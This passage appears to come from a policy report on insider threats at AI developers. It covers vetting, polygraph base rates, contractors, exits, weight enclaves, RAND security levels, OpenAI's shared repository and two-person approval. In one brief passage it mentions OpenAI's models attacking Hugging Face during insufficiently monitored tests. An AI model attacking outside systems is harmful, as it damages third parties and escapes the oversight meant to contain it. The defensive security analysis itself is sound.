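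A developer gains more by checking that the person it hired is the one doing the work. A new employee can collect their laptop from someone who interviewed them and spend their first week with the team. An accomplice can take a drug test in the new hire's place, but would struggle to discuss training code with colleagues for five days. If a developer's most sensitive work is done in its own offices, this kind of impersonation is a small threat there, and the company can concentrate its identity checks on remote staff and contractors.

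Employers could also catch more false applicants by sharing information with each other. Okta, a company that sells identity software, linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 job interviews at some 5,000 companies, according to CyberScoop. Each identity averaged about 50 interviews, but few employers would have seen the same one twice. Employers that share names have to respect privacy law and give the people named a chance to show that they are real, particularly since a name may belong to a victim of identity theft.

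### Background, money and outside interests

Philby would have passed every check in the table. When applicants use their own names, an employer has to ask what in their lives might lead them to misuse their access or give someone else a way to pressure them into it.

Gekker and colleagues point out that ordinary commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. These checks catch a hidden conviction or a false CV, but not heavy debts or contact with a foreign intelligence service. Investigations for a US government security clearance also cover finances, foreign travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media, and applicants who lie may face prosecution. Gekker and colleagues propose either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or borrowing parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence. They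 acknowledge that overly restrictive vetting could slow research and put off good candidates.

The government's own record suggests only modest expectations for vetting. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes all held clearances while they spied. James Fondren regained his while he was writing papers at Tai Shen Kuo's request. A clearance shows that investigators found nothing disqualifying when they looked. These failures don't show that vetting is useless, because nobody can count the people it turned away or deterred from applying.

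Employers check finances for debts that might make a bribe tempting, and for money with no obvious source. Debts matter because money is a common motive for spying. Unexplained money is a weaker sign of spying, because most of the recent spies in Herbig's data received no payment, and it is weaker still at an AI company whose shares have made some staff rich. An employer who finds a serious debt can also help, for example with advice or a loan, which is more likely to reduce the risk than a note on a file.

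A declaration of outside interests asks employees to list other jobs, directorships, investments and paid talks. It mostly helps honest people, who may not realise that a consultancy creates a conflict. A dishonest employee will leave things out, but the company can then act on the omission, which is much easier to prove than spying. It can check some answers against public registers of company directors. A declaration could have been useful with someone like Linwei Ding, whom a Chinese start-up offered a senior post while he worked at Google.

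All of these checks go out of date. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells insider-detection software, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that the traditional approach verifies someone's identity and then trusts what they do, so it can miss a threat that develops later. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically and whenever a person's access changes significantly. For example, if a support engineer who passed a light check two years ago is about to start administering the servers that hold model weights, they should pass the checks for the new job before getting the new accounts. The company should explain that everyone who takes the job is checked this way, so that nobody takes it as an accusation.

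Restoring access to an account also needs an identity check, because an attacker who can't get hired may pose as an employee who has forgotten a password. Voice of America's Korean service (2026) reports that the FBI, in a campaign launched in November, advises companies to verify identity before giving a new employee an account and again before restoring anyone's access.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

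A company might try to avoid these judgements by testing everyone. The best-known analysis of that idea is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, published in 2003 by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The report includes an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies.

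In the example, the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The council's committee thought real screening would probably be less accurate. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before they fail someone, and the table shows two choices.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare innocent employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
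| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

With the first setting, the test fails 16% of the 9,990 innocent employees, so investigators would have to find eight spies among 1,606 suspects. The other two spies would pass and could cite their results if anyone suspected them. The second setting gives investigators a manageable 41 suspects but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on them for screening employees. US law forbids most private employers from using them for this purpose.

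The same arithmetic applies to personality questionnaires, searches of social media and software that scores employees for risk. At a developer with 2,000 employees and one spy, a test as accurate as this one would have an 80% chance of catching the spy and would fail about 320 innocent people. A test that caught eight of the ten spies in the council's example and was right about half the people it failed could fail only eight of the 9,990 innocent employees, or fewer than one in a thousand. The research on warning signs has found nothing close to that accurate.

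A failed test is stronger evidence when the company already has good reason to suspect a small group. If one of 50 people must have taken a file, the same test would fail about eight innocent people, and a person who failed would have roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being the thief. That chance is higher only because the base rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, and a failed test would still be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

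Mass checks make sense when the follow-up is quick and harmless. If screening 10,000 applicants raises 1,600 false alarms that a call to a university can settle, the company loses some staff time. But interrogating 1,600 wrongly flagged employees, or quietly keeping them off good projects, would probably lose the company the goodwill that leads people to report suspicious approaches.

### Contractors and suppliers

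Vetting is usually weaker for people who aren't on the developer's payroll. Customer support agents, data labellers, cleaners and server technicians may work for another firm, which chose and supervises them. Some have access to the developer's data or buildings, and they often earn far less than its engineers and have less reason to be loyal to it.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' data. The criminals wanted to use the data to deceive the customers. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same amount for information leading to their arrest. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* puts the cost at $400 million, the top of the range Coinbase estimated at the time.

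Probably no check at the hiring stage would have prevented this. The agents were presumably who they claimed to be, and a background check can't detect bribes offered later. The limits on their access did help. Coinbase said that the agents exposed no passwords, private keys or funds, and that the theft affected only a small subset of customers. The criminals could still use the account data to pose as the company, and Coinbase promised to reimburse customers tricked this way.

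An AI developer should assume that someone may offer a support agent more than a year's wages for users' conversations, and should decide with that risk in mind how many conversations one agent needs to see.

Customers are suing TaskUs, a Texas company that supplied services to Coinbase, alleging that it failed to protect their information from a bribery scheme involving its employees. A federal judge in New York dismissed some of the claims in July 2026 (Perera, 2026, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*). Coinbase has since confirmed a separate incident in which another contractor improperly looked at the data of about 30 customers. TechRadar speculates that this contractor may also have taken a bribe.

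North Korean workers also use suppliers. Erick Ntekereze Prince, who pleaded guilty in Florida in November 2025, ran a company that sold the services of "certified" IT workers while knowing that they were abroad and using false identities. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), Michael Barnhart of the insider-threat company DTEX says that a growing number of staffing firms unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have checked them. In that scheme, conspirators allegedly used background-check firms to choose whose identities to steal. A supplier's assurance that it has screened its people is therefore weak evidence, even if the supplier believes it.

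Governments have the same problem despite their stricter rules. An FBI official said in July 2026 that the bureau had just found a North Korean remote worker at a federal agency. Experts quoted in Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) said the worker was very probably a contractor, since a federal job requires much more proof of identity. Donald Blersch, a former official who now advises a risk-assessment company, said that even contractors whose work is far removed from government may have access to a supplier's network and, through it, to government systems.

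None of the employers described in the 2026 prosecutions is identified as a supplier to a leading AI developer. This is only slightly reassuring, because prosecutors do not name most of the victims.

The FBI recommends that companies educate their suppliers about false workers. A supplier that earns money for every post it fills may not be eager to learn, so a developer should put its requirements into the contract. The contract can require the supplier to name its workers, get the developer's consent before using substitutes or subcontractors, let the developer carry out the identity check itself, and report any departure the same day. For a few jobs, it may be simpler for the developer to hire people directly, pay them properly and have its own managers supervise them.

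### The dispute over foreign nationals

Some officials and campaigners want AI companies to restrict hiring by nationality. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials see technology companies employing Chinese nationals as a national security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has raised similar concerns about foreign nationals in general. According to Mint, she told Fox News that a spy doesn't need to steal a model, because knowing what a company is working on and with whom is already valuable.

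Supporters can point to two cases, though the second is weaker evidence. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets for the benefit of China. In October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and had photographed other parts of the office. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer notes that the only charge is under a recording law. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for any government.

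The best argument for tighter rules is that a government can coerce even an honest, loyal employee. It can threaten the employee's parents if they live under its control, but it has much less leverage over someone whose whole family lives in California. No hiring interview would predict who would give in to such a threat. Because a developer can't recover stolen weights, supporters say it should avoid the risk even if very few people are ever pressured.

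A developer that excluded foreign nationals would lose people it can't easily replace. Some of them would take their skills to competitors, including competitors in China, so a ban intended to keep knowledge from China could send some of it there.

The law also limits what a company may do. US employers generally can't reject people for their national origin, or reject citizens and many permanent residents for their citizenship status. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires citizens. These limits apply even to checks for North Korean fraud. In Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, lawyers at Holland & Knight tell employers to balance their search for false workers against discrimination, immigration and privacy law. A company that demands extra documents only from applicants with Asian names would risk a discrimination lawsuit.

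A citizenship rule would also miss the North Korean fraud, because the workers typically apply to American companies as Americans. Their accomplices included US citizens, one of them serving in the military. Bergersen, Fondren, Ames, Hanssen and Montes were also citizens. Foreign ties do matter, since divided loyalties were the main motive for more than a third of the recent spies in Herbig's database. But a citizenship rule would have excluded none of them, because the database covers only citizens.

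The United States has already tried concentrating on one country, through the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The initiative targeted economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and later also pursued many university researchers accused of hiding Chinese funding. Its defenders can cite serious results, above all the conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain aviation technology from engineers at American companies. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT.

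*MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some cases were still open. When the department ended the initiative, the official in charge said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Such a perception is a security problem for an AI company, because an employee whose family is under threat has to trust the company enough to ask for help.

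The arithmetic in the polygraph example is also a reason not to ban nationals of a hostile state. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would give in to a recruiter, and those nationals were ten times as likely to. Then 99 of every 100 people the ban excluded would not have given in. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has published data that could replace it.

The argument about families is sound, but it supports a narrower rule than a ban. A developer can ask everyone who will have access to the weights, citizens included, whether a foreign government could put pressure on them or their relatives. It can then limit what any one of them could take, and arrange in advance whom they should call if a threat comes. This rule treats a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai the same as a Chinese colleague, who is in much the same position.

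### When people leave

Many employees who leave AI companies go to a rival. Mint reports that Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs. Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim in a suit against an engineer who went to OpenAI. These are allegations from one side of each dispute.

On a departing employee's last day, the developer should close their accounts, collect their laptop and badge, and ask them to confirm in writing that they have kept no files. Closing the accounts prevents the person from getting back in through the network later, as the dismissed chief information officer did in Shaw and Sellers's account. Shared passwords, cloud keys the person created, logins at suppliers, and AI agents still running with the person's permissions are easy to forget. Contractors need the same treatment, but the developer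 may not know that one has left unless the supplier tells it.

These measures can't recover a file that someone copied a month before resigning. Monitoring can show a company what a person recently downloaded when they give notice, but the company can't remove what they remember. California, where many leading American developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a researcher there can take much the same job at another developer as long as they leave the files behind.

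Trade-secret suits work best when they concern files. A company that sues in the United States has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a signed exit form and a record of closed accounts may help its case. A judge can order a former employee to return documents or stop using them. But the order comes after the copying, and it has little force against someone who has already left for a country that won't enforce it.

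Exit agreements should also allow whistleblowing. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, and a company that tells its staff otherwise gives them a reason to go to outsiders first.

The company that hires the engineer also has reason to be careful, because a rival's files on its servers could bring a lawsuit, and a recruit who offers it stolen documents may well steal from it when they leave. It can have new employees confirm that they have not brought a former employer's files, and tell their managers not to ask for any.

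## Limiting what one person can take or change

Limits on access still work when vetting has missed someone. If a support worker can open only the conversations that customers have sent them, a criminal who bribes the worker gets only those conversations. The same limits reduce the damage from a stolen password, a mistake or an AI agent that misuses its account.

### Fewer people, for less time

The simplest limit is on the number of people who can read the weights. In Sella Nevo's example, a company that gave 50 people access had about a 64% chance of at least one theft. With ten such people, the chance falls to about 18%. Vetting would have to cut each person's risk by 80% to achieve the same result with all 50.

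Many of the people who remain need access only occasionally. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends just-in-time access for administrators of sensitive systems. An administrator's account normally has no special powers. When a server needs repair, the administrator requests powers for that job and cites a ticket or change request. The system withdraws the powers after a set period and keeps a record of their use. If an administrator needs them for two hours a month, the account has them for only 24 hours a year. A thief who took over the account at any other time would have to get a request approved before using them.

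A recruited insider can still invent a reason for access or wait for a real one. But the company can check the stated reason against what the person did. For example, an engineer who asked for access to repair a server should have repaired it. This protection weakens if managers approve every request without reading it.

Permissions can also depend on more than a job title. Before opening a file for someone, a system can check which project they work on, where they are and whether the company manages their laptop. A researcher who changes teams then automatically loses access to the old team's files, as long as someone updates the project list.

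### Using weights without being able to copy them

Researchers who run or study a model rarely need their own copy of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could let them work on the weights without giving them a copy. The weights of the most capable models would stay in Weight Enclaves, small isolated networks that each occupy a single site. Training, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings would happen there. Researchers would write code outside the enclave, and it would run inside only after it had passed testing and been cryptographically signed. They would get the results back, but nobody could open an interactive coding session inside the enclave.

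This arrangement also limits what one person can change. An engineer who wanted to sabotage a training run, as an intern in China reportedly did, would have to get the altered code through testing. Testing should stop crude tampering, but a subtle flaw may pass because tests catch only the kinds of problems their writers anticipated.

Results leave the enclave through a connection with a hard limit on its speed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices a theft in progress. They don't specify a speed, but if the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief running it at full speed the whole time would need about 231 days to copy them. The same connection could carry more than 16,000 English words a second, far more than a research team can read.

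The limit works only if the weights are much larger than everything the model legitimately sends out. Thousands of AI agents that write code and reason at length might need a faster connection, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

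The enclaves would sit inside a wider research network with no connection to the internet. An outsider with an employee's password couldn't log in from abroad, and an employee couldn't email a file out. But the company also couldn't sell online access to a model kept there. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for that work than for serving customers.

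Data still has to enter the network, but it would first wait in a separate staging area while software screened it for malicious content and people reviewed what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, so such an attacker would still benefit from an insider who knows what the filters miss.

### Rooms and devices

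Network controls can't stop someone from photographing a screen or recording a conversation. The draft standard would allow access to the research network only from "Red Zones", which are normally windowless rooms with radio shielding and a pair of interlocking doors to stop one person from following another in. Phones, cameras and microphones would stay outside. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting would need an escort.

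The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, shows why rooms need their own controls. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. But restrictions on an engineer's computer account wouldn't keep a recorder out of a meeting. A company would need to lock the room, ban devices from it or search it regularly. It could limit these measures to the few rooms where executives discuss secrets.

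### Why algorithmic insights are harder to contain

A developer can keep its weights on a small number of servers, and must keep them off laptops to meet security level 2 (SL2) or higher in RAND's 2024 study. It can't confine algorithmic insights in the same way, because engineers have to write them down, discuss them and remember them. Limiting the speed of outgoing data doesn't protect these insights either, because a page describing a new training method would get through in a fraction of a second.

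In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI employees and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. Even perfect protection for those systems would not have prevented this theft.

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

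Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The transformer is the design behind today's leading language models, and experts who advised the RAND study pointed out that someone could have leaked its attention mechanism in a conversation at a party. Knowing which approaches failed can also help a rival.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the main way to protect insights. A developer might separate the people who design new models from those who prepare training data, or research prototypes from the systems that customers use. A recruit in one group could then describe only that group's work. The boundaries have to match how people work, because compartments don't limit what a recruit can reveal if the company grants everyone an exception.

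### RAND's five insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to RAND's five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A company can aim for one level for its weights and another for its insights, and it decides which insights deserve protection.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How it divides information | What it demands of staff |
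|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No compartments | Secure logins, monitored devices, confidentiality agreements |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training, no sensitive work over personal email or text, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Named compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | Background screening, no personal devices or USB drives, clear desks, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
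| ISL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships that could expose them to pressure, review of publications, remote work only from approved sites, compulsory leave, searches on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, no discussion outside approved areas, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site |

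For staff, the largest change comes between ISL3 and ISL4. Up to ISL3, the rules mostly cover what people do at work and with company equipment, and are similar to those defence contractors already follow. From ISL4, they also cover employees' travel, relationships and social media posts.

ISL4 is also the first level with a structural defence against an employee planted by a foreign intelligence service. Separate encryption keys should confine that person to one compartment. The employee could still pass on everything in that compartment, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such people to remain difficult to detect.

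At ISL5, only people cleared by a single country's government may work on the most sensitive insights, which would exclude most foreign researchers. A developer could apply ISL5 to a few insights and let foreign researchers work on the rest, but it would lose their help on what is presumably its most important research.

The levels are based mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, and the study lists only one as an expert in AI research. The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as soundproofing and shielding were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Intelligence officers have presumably seen more of the attacks these measures prevent, but they are also used to employers that can impose them.

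### What the SL5 standard asks of people

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but add that these contributions don't imply endorsement. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, and many other requirements will come later.

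The company sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by what each job lets a person access. Everyone fills in a background disclosure modelled on the US government's clearance form. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also repeats it when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

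Employees' obligations grow with their access. At the first two levels, they sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At the third, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also notify the company of travel. The fifth level is for custodians of the weights, who follow special procedures and accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Under the two-person rule, one of these custodians must take part in any operation on the weights.

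Some of these requirements may be hard to enforce. A California court would probably not uphold a restriction that stopped a former custodian from joining a competitor. Thiergart and colleagues also question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want, and they haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens. They are unsure whether a facility's certification means much if it comes from the company's own security chief, as the draft allows.

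They are most doubtful about private vetting. A company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, and they think it may need the government's help to screen people well enough against a top-priority state operation. The limits on access are partly a response to this weakness. A custodian who had fooled every interviewer would still need a second person in the room and months of uninterrupted copying through the connection.

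### OpenAI's shared code repository

A dispute over OpenAI's code shows how much ordinary access can expose. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, five people familiar with the company described years of internal complaints about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

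OpenAI disputes part of this. It says the shared repository doesn't contain all of its code, and contains neither the critical details of its models nor their weights. It also says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, and most of the critics are anonymous.

Both accounts may be true, however. A repository without weights can still reveal how a company trains and tests its models, and a statement about "much" of the most sensitive work doesn't cover all of it. By RAND's levels, giving people broad access to sensitive projects they don't work on falls short of ISL2.

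OpenAI and one of the five sources say the company has restricted access to sensitive research. OpenAI also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three people said it hadn't done before. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. Earlier, while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only selected staff could discuss it, and only in parts of the office, according to Ferra.ru's short Russian report *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*.

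Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another round of internal security work and higher rewards for outsiders who report flaws, up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. The rewards may help keep intruders out, but they don't help the company decide which of its own employees need to see a project.

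AI search tools make broad access more dangerous. The size and complexity of the shared repository may once have deterred some thieves. An AI agent can now read through it and pick out what matters, so an employee no longer needs to know where a secret is or understand the code around it to steal it.

The Alfozan case includes an example that didn't involve code. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. A tool that answers such questions for any engineer saves a spy a lot of work, whatever a court decides about the recorder.

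Broad access can also help outsiders, because every employee account that can read the whole shared repository is another way for an intruder to reach all of it. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, used a model from Anthropic to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. They reported this to OpenAI, which said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

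Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI assistants may reveal information from a compartment to people without access to it. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the assistant's search to files the person asking could open. Even then, the assistant may combine many individually harmless documents into a sensitive answer. A company reviewing access should therefore check both which folders an ordinary employee can open and what that employee could learn by questioning the assistant for an afternoon.

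### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback of these limits is that they slow work down. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Nobody can say whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack, but the exchange suggests that managers may put a deadline ahead of security even when staff warn them of a specific risk. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

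Nobody seems to have measured how much strict controls slow AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a 10% slowdown as an example in his essay series Situational Awareness. At that rate, a company loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead, the slowdown would be worth accepting as long as the controls lowered the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 10 percentage points. For a company with a three-month lead, they would have to lower it by at least 40 points. This calculation leaves out any harm the thief might do with the technology, which the company may not have to pay for.

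Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, although the country would be better off if all of them accepted the same delay. His argument supports common rules more than asking each company to slow down on its own.

Compartments also make it harder to combine ideas. A researcher may need to know how a model's design interacts with its training data, but if both areas were top compartments, ISL5 would stop one person from working in both. Teams may repeat each other's failed experiments. Fewer colleagues can notice sabotage or a dangerous flaw, so a developer needs independent reviewers who are allowed into several compartments. Those reviewers become attractive targets for recruitment.

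Some researchers may leave rather than accept travel approvals and searches. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract staff. No public figures appear to exist on how many people strict security drives away. Each departure also creates a security risk, because former employees are one of the ways RAND expects insights to leak.

The RAND study's experts disagreed about whether the benefits justify these costs, though both sides generally accepted that strong controls are expensive and that states are a serious threat. The answer depends on how valuable a particular insight is and how long it stays valuable.

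### Military-grade security and open research

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies need security comparable to that of secret weapons programmes, including government clearances, shielded offices for researchers, and guarded data centres without internet connections. He expects that only a few dozen people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and isolate them. His model is quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people in the business have told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage.

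The comparison with trading firms shows that a private company can protect knowledge in people's heads without becoming part of the government. It is weaker evidence that a company can keep that knowledge from spies, because foreign intelligence services may never have tried as hard to steal from trading firms as from AI developers. Firms that lost secrets also have little reason to disclose it.

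*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes a more selective approach. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, intermediate ones would face safety evaluations and secrecy for their most sensitive parts, and only high-risk ones would need cleared staff and government-audited data centres. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, notes that countries already guard nuclear facilities this way. He argues that companies' own incentives are not enough. OpenAI's recent record partly supports him, since the largest changes Reuters described came after public incidents and years of warnings.

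Supporters of openness can point to AI's history. Researchers published the transformer and the technique of training models on human feedback, which made chatbots more useful. Even Aschenbrenner acknowledges that companies published nearly everything until a few years before he wrote. Much of the rapid improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2023 therefore happened while researchers could build on each other's work. Openness may not have caused that improvement, because spending on AI also rose enormously, but this history makes it hard to argue that secrecy is necessary for progress.

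Secrecy also protects an insight only until someone else discovers it. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced models that competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through its own innovations. Its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Tighter security at American companies would not have prevented DeepSeek's own innovations, though supporters of secrecy can reply that the case shows how valuable good algorithms are.

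Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep fission research secret from Nazi Germany, while Niels Bohr insisted that physics must never have secrets. Szilard's side won, and the wartime project divided its work into compartments, but Soviet spies still got in. Imperfect secrecy can still be worthwhile, particularly when a delay of a year or two matters, but developers can't count on even military methods to keep a secret indefinitely.

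The arguments for openness apply mainly to insights. Publishing a training technique may lead other researchers to improve it, whereas letting hundreds of a developer's employees copy its weights does little for science. A developer can therefore restrict access to its weights much more tightly than access to its research discussions. Need-to-know sharing and the formal compartments of ISL3 seem a reasonable minimum for insights a company has decided not to publish. The evidence for applying ISL4 or ISL5 to a whole research staff is much weaker, because nobody knows how much these levels would slow the work or how many people would leave.

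A developer can still prepare for the higher levels before deciding to use them. Secure buildings and vetting programmes take years to set up, and Aschenbrenner argues that gradual changes would disrupt research less than a sudden government crackdown. A company could build one shielded site and run a single project there, which would also provide a first measurement of how much the added security slows the work.

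## Requiring several people to agree, and stopping an attacker from dividing them

Even when a developer limits access tightly, a few people still have to move model weights, change training code or decide who gets access. Under the two-person rule, a second authorised person must approve each of these actions, so a hostile actor has to corrupt or deceive two people instead of one.

### How joint approval works

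The general form of the rule is k-of-n approval, in which any k members of a group of n have to agree. Under a 2-of-10 rule, any two of ten custodians can release a file. A company can enforce this with software that holds a request until enough people have signed it, or with cryptography, such as a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest version, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian gets a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. A rule that requires three people uses a parabola instead, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

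This protects the key only while it is in pieces. Once two custodians combine their points, the whole key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. Approval software has a similar weakness, because an administrator who can add names to the list of approvers, or reset two people's passwords, can satisfy the rule alone. Anyone assessing a company should find the smallest number of people who could bypass the rule, which may be lower than the number in the policy.

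The threshold also determines how many people it takes to block an action. If k of n people must approve, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals, which is nine under a 2-of-10 rule but only two under a 9-of-10 rule. A high threshold suits copying model weights, because delay does little harm. It is dangerous for disconnecting a server that an intruder has entered. One person should be able to cut off access in an emergency, but restoring it should require several.

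Leading developers say they use joint approval. Anthropic requires two-party authorisation for access to model weights, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*. This is one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, puts sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for this level of protection. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that these measures would stop an employee working with a foreign intelligence service.

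OpenAI requires approval from several people before it grants access to unreleased weights or changes its research infrastructure, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes software in which GPT-4 suggests a role that would give an employee the access they need. People check the suggestion, and several must approve it if the role's policy requires that.

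Approving a person's access gives weaker protection than approving each use of it. If two colleagues grant an engineer access for a week, the engineer may be able to act alone until the week ends. The draft SL5 standard is stricter because it would require a custodian to take part in every operation on the weights.

### What a second approver adds

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year (an invented figure) that a hostile actor compromises any given authorised person, either by recruiting them or by taking over their account. If these events are independent, Nevo's method gives the chance that at least one of n people is compromised. The chance that at least two are compromised is lower by the probability of exactly one being compromised, which is n × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>n−1</sup>.

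| Authorised people | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% |

Without joint approval, one compromised person can carry out a theft. A company that cuts the number of people with access from 50 to ten and also adopts a two-person rule reduces its yearly risk of theft from 39.5% to 0.43%. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because two employees recruited by different countries wouldn't know about each other and couldn't easily combine their approvals.

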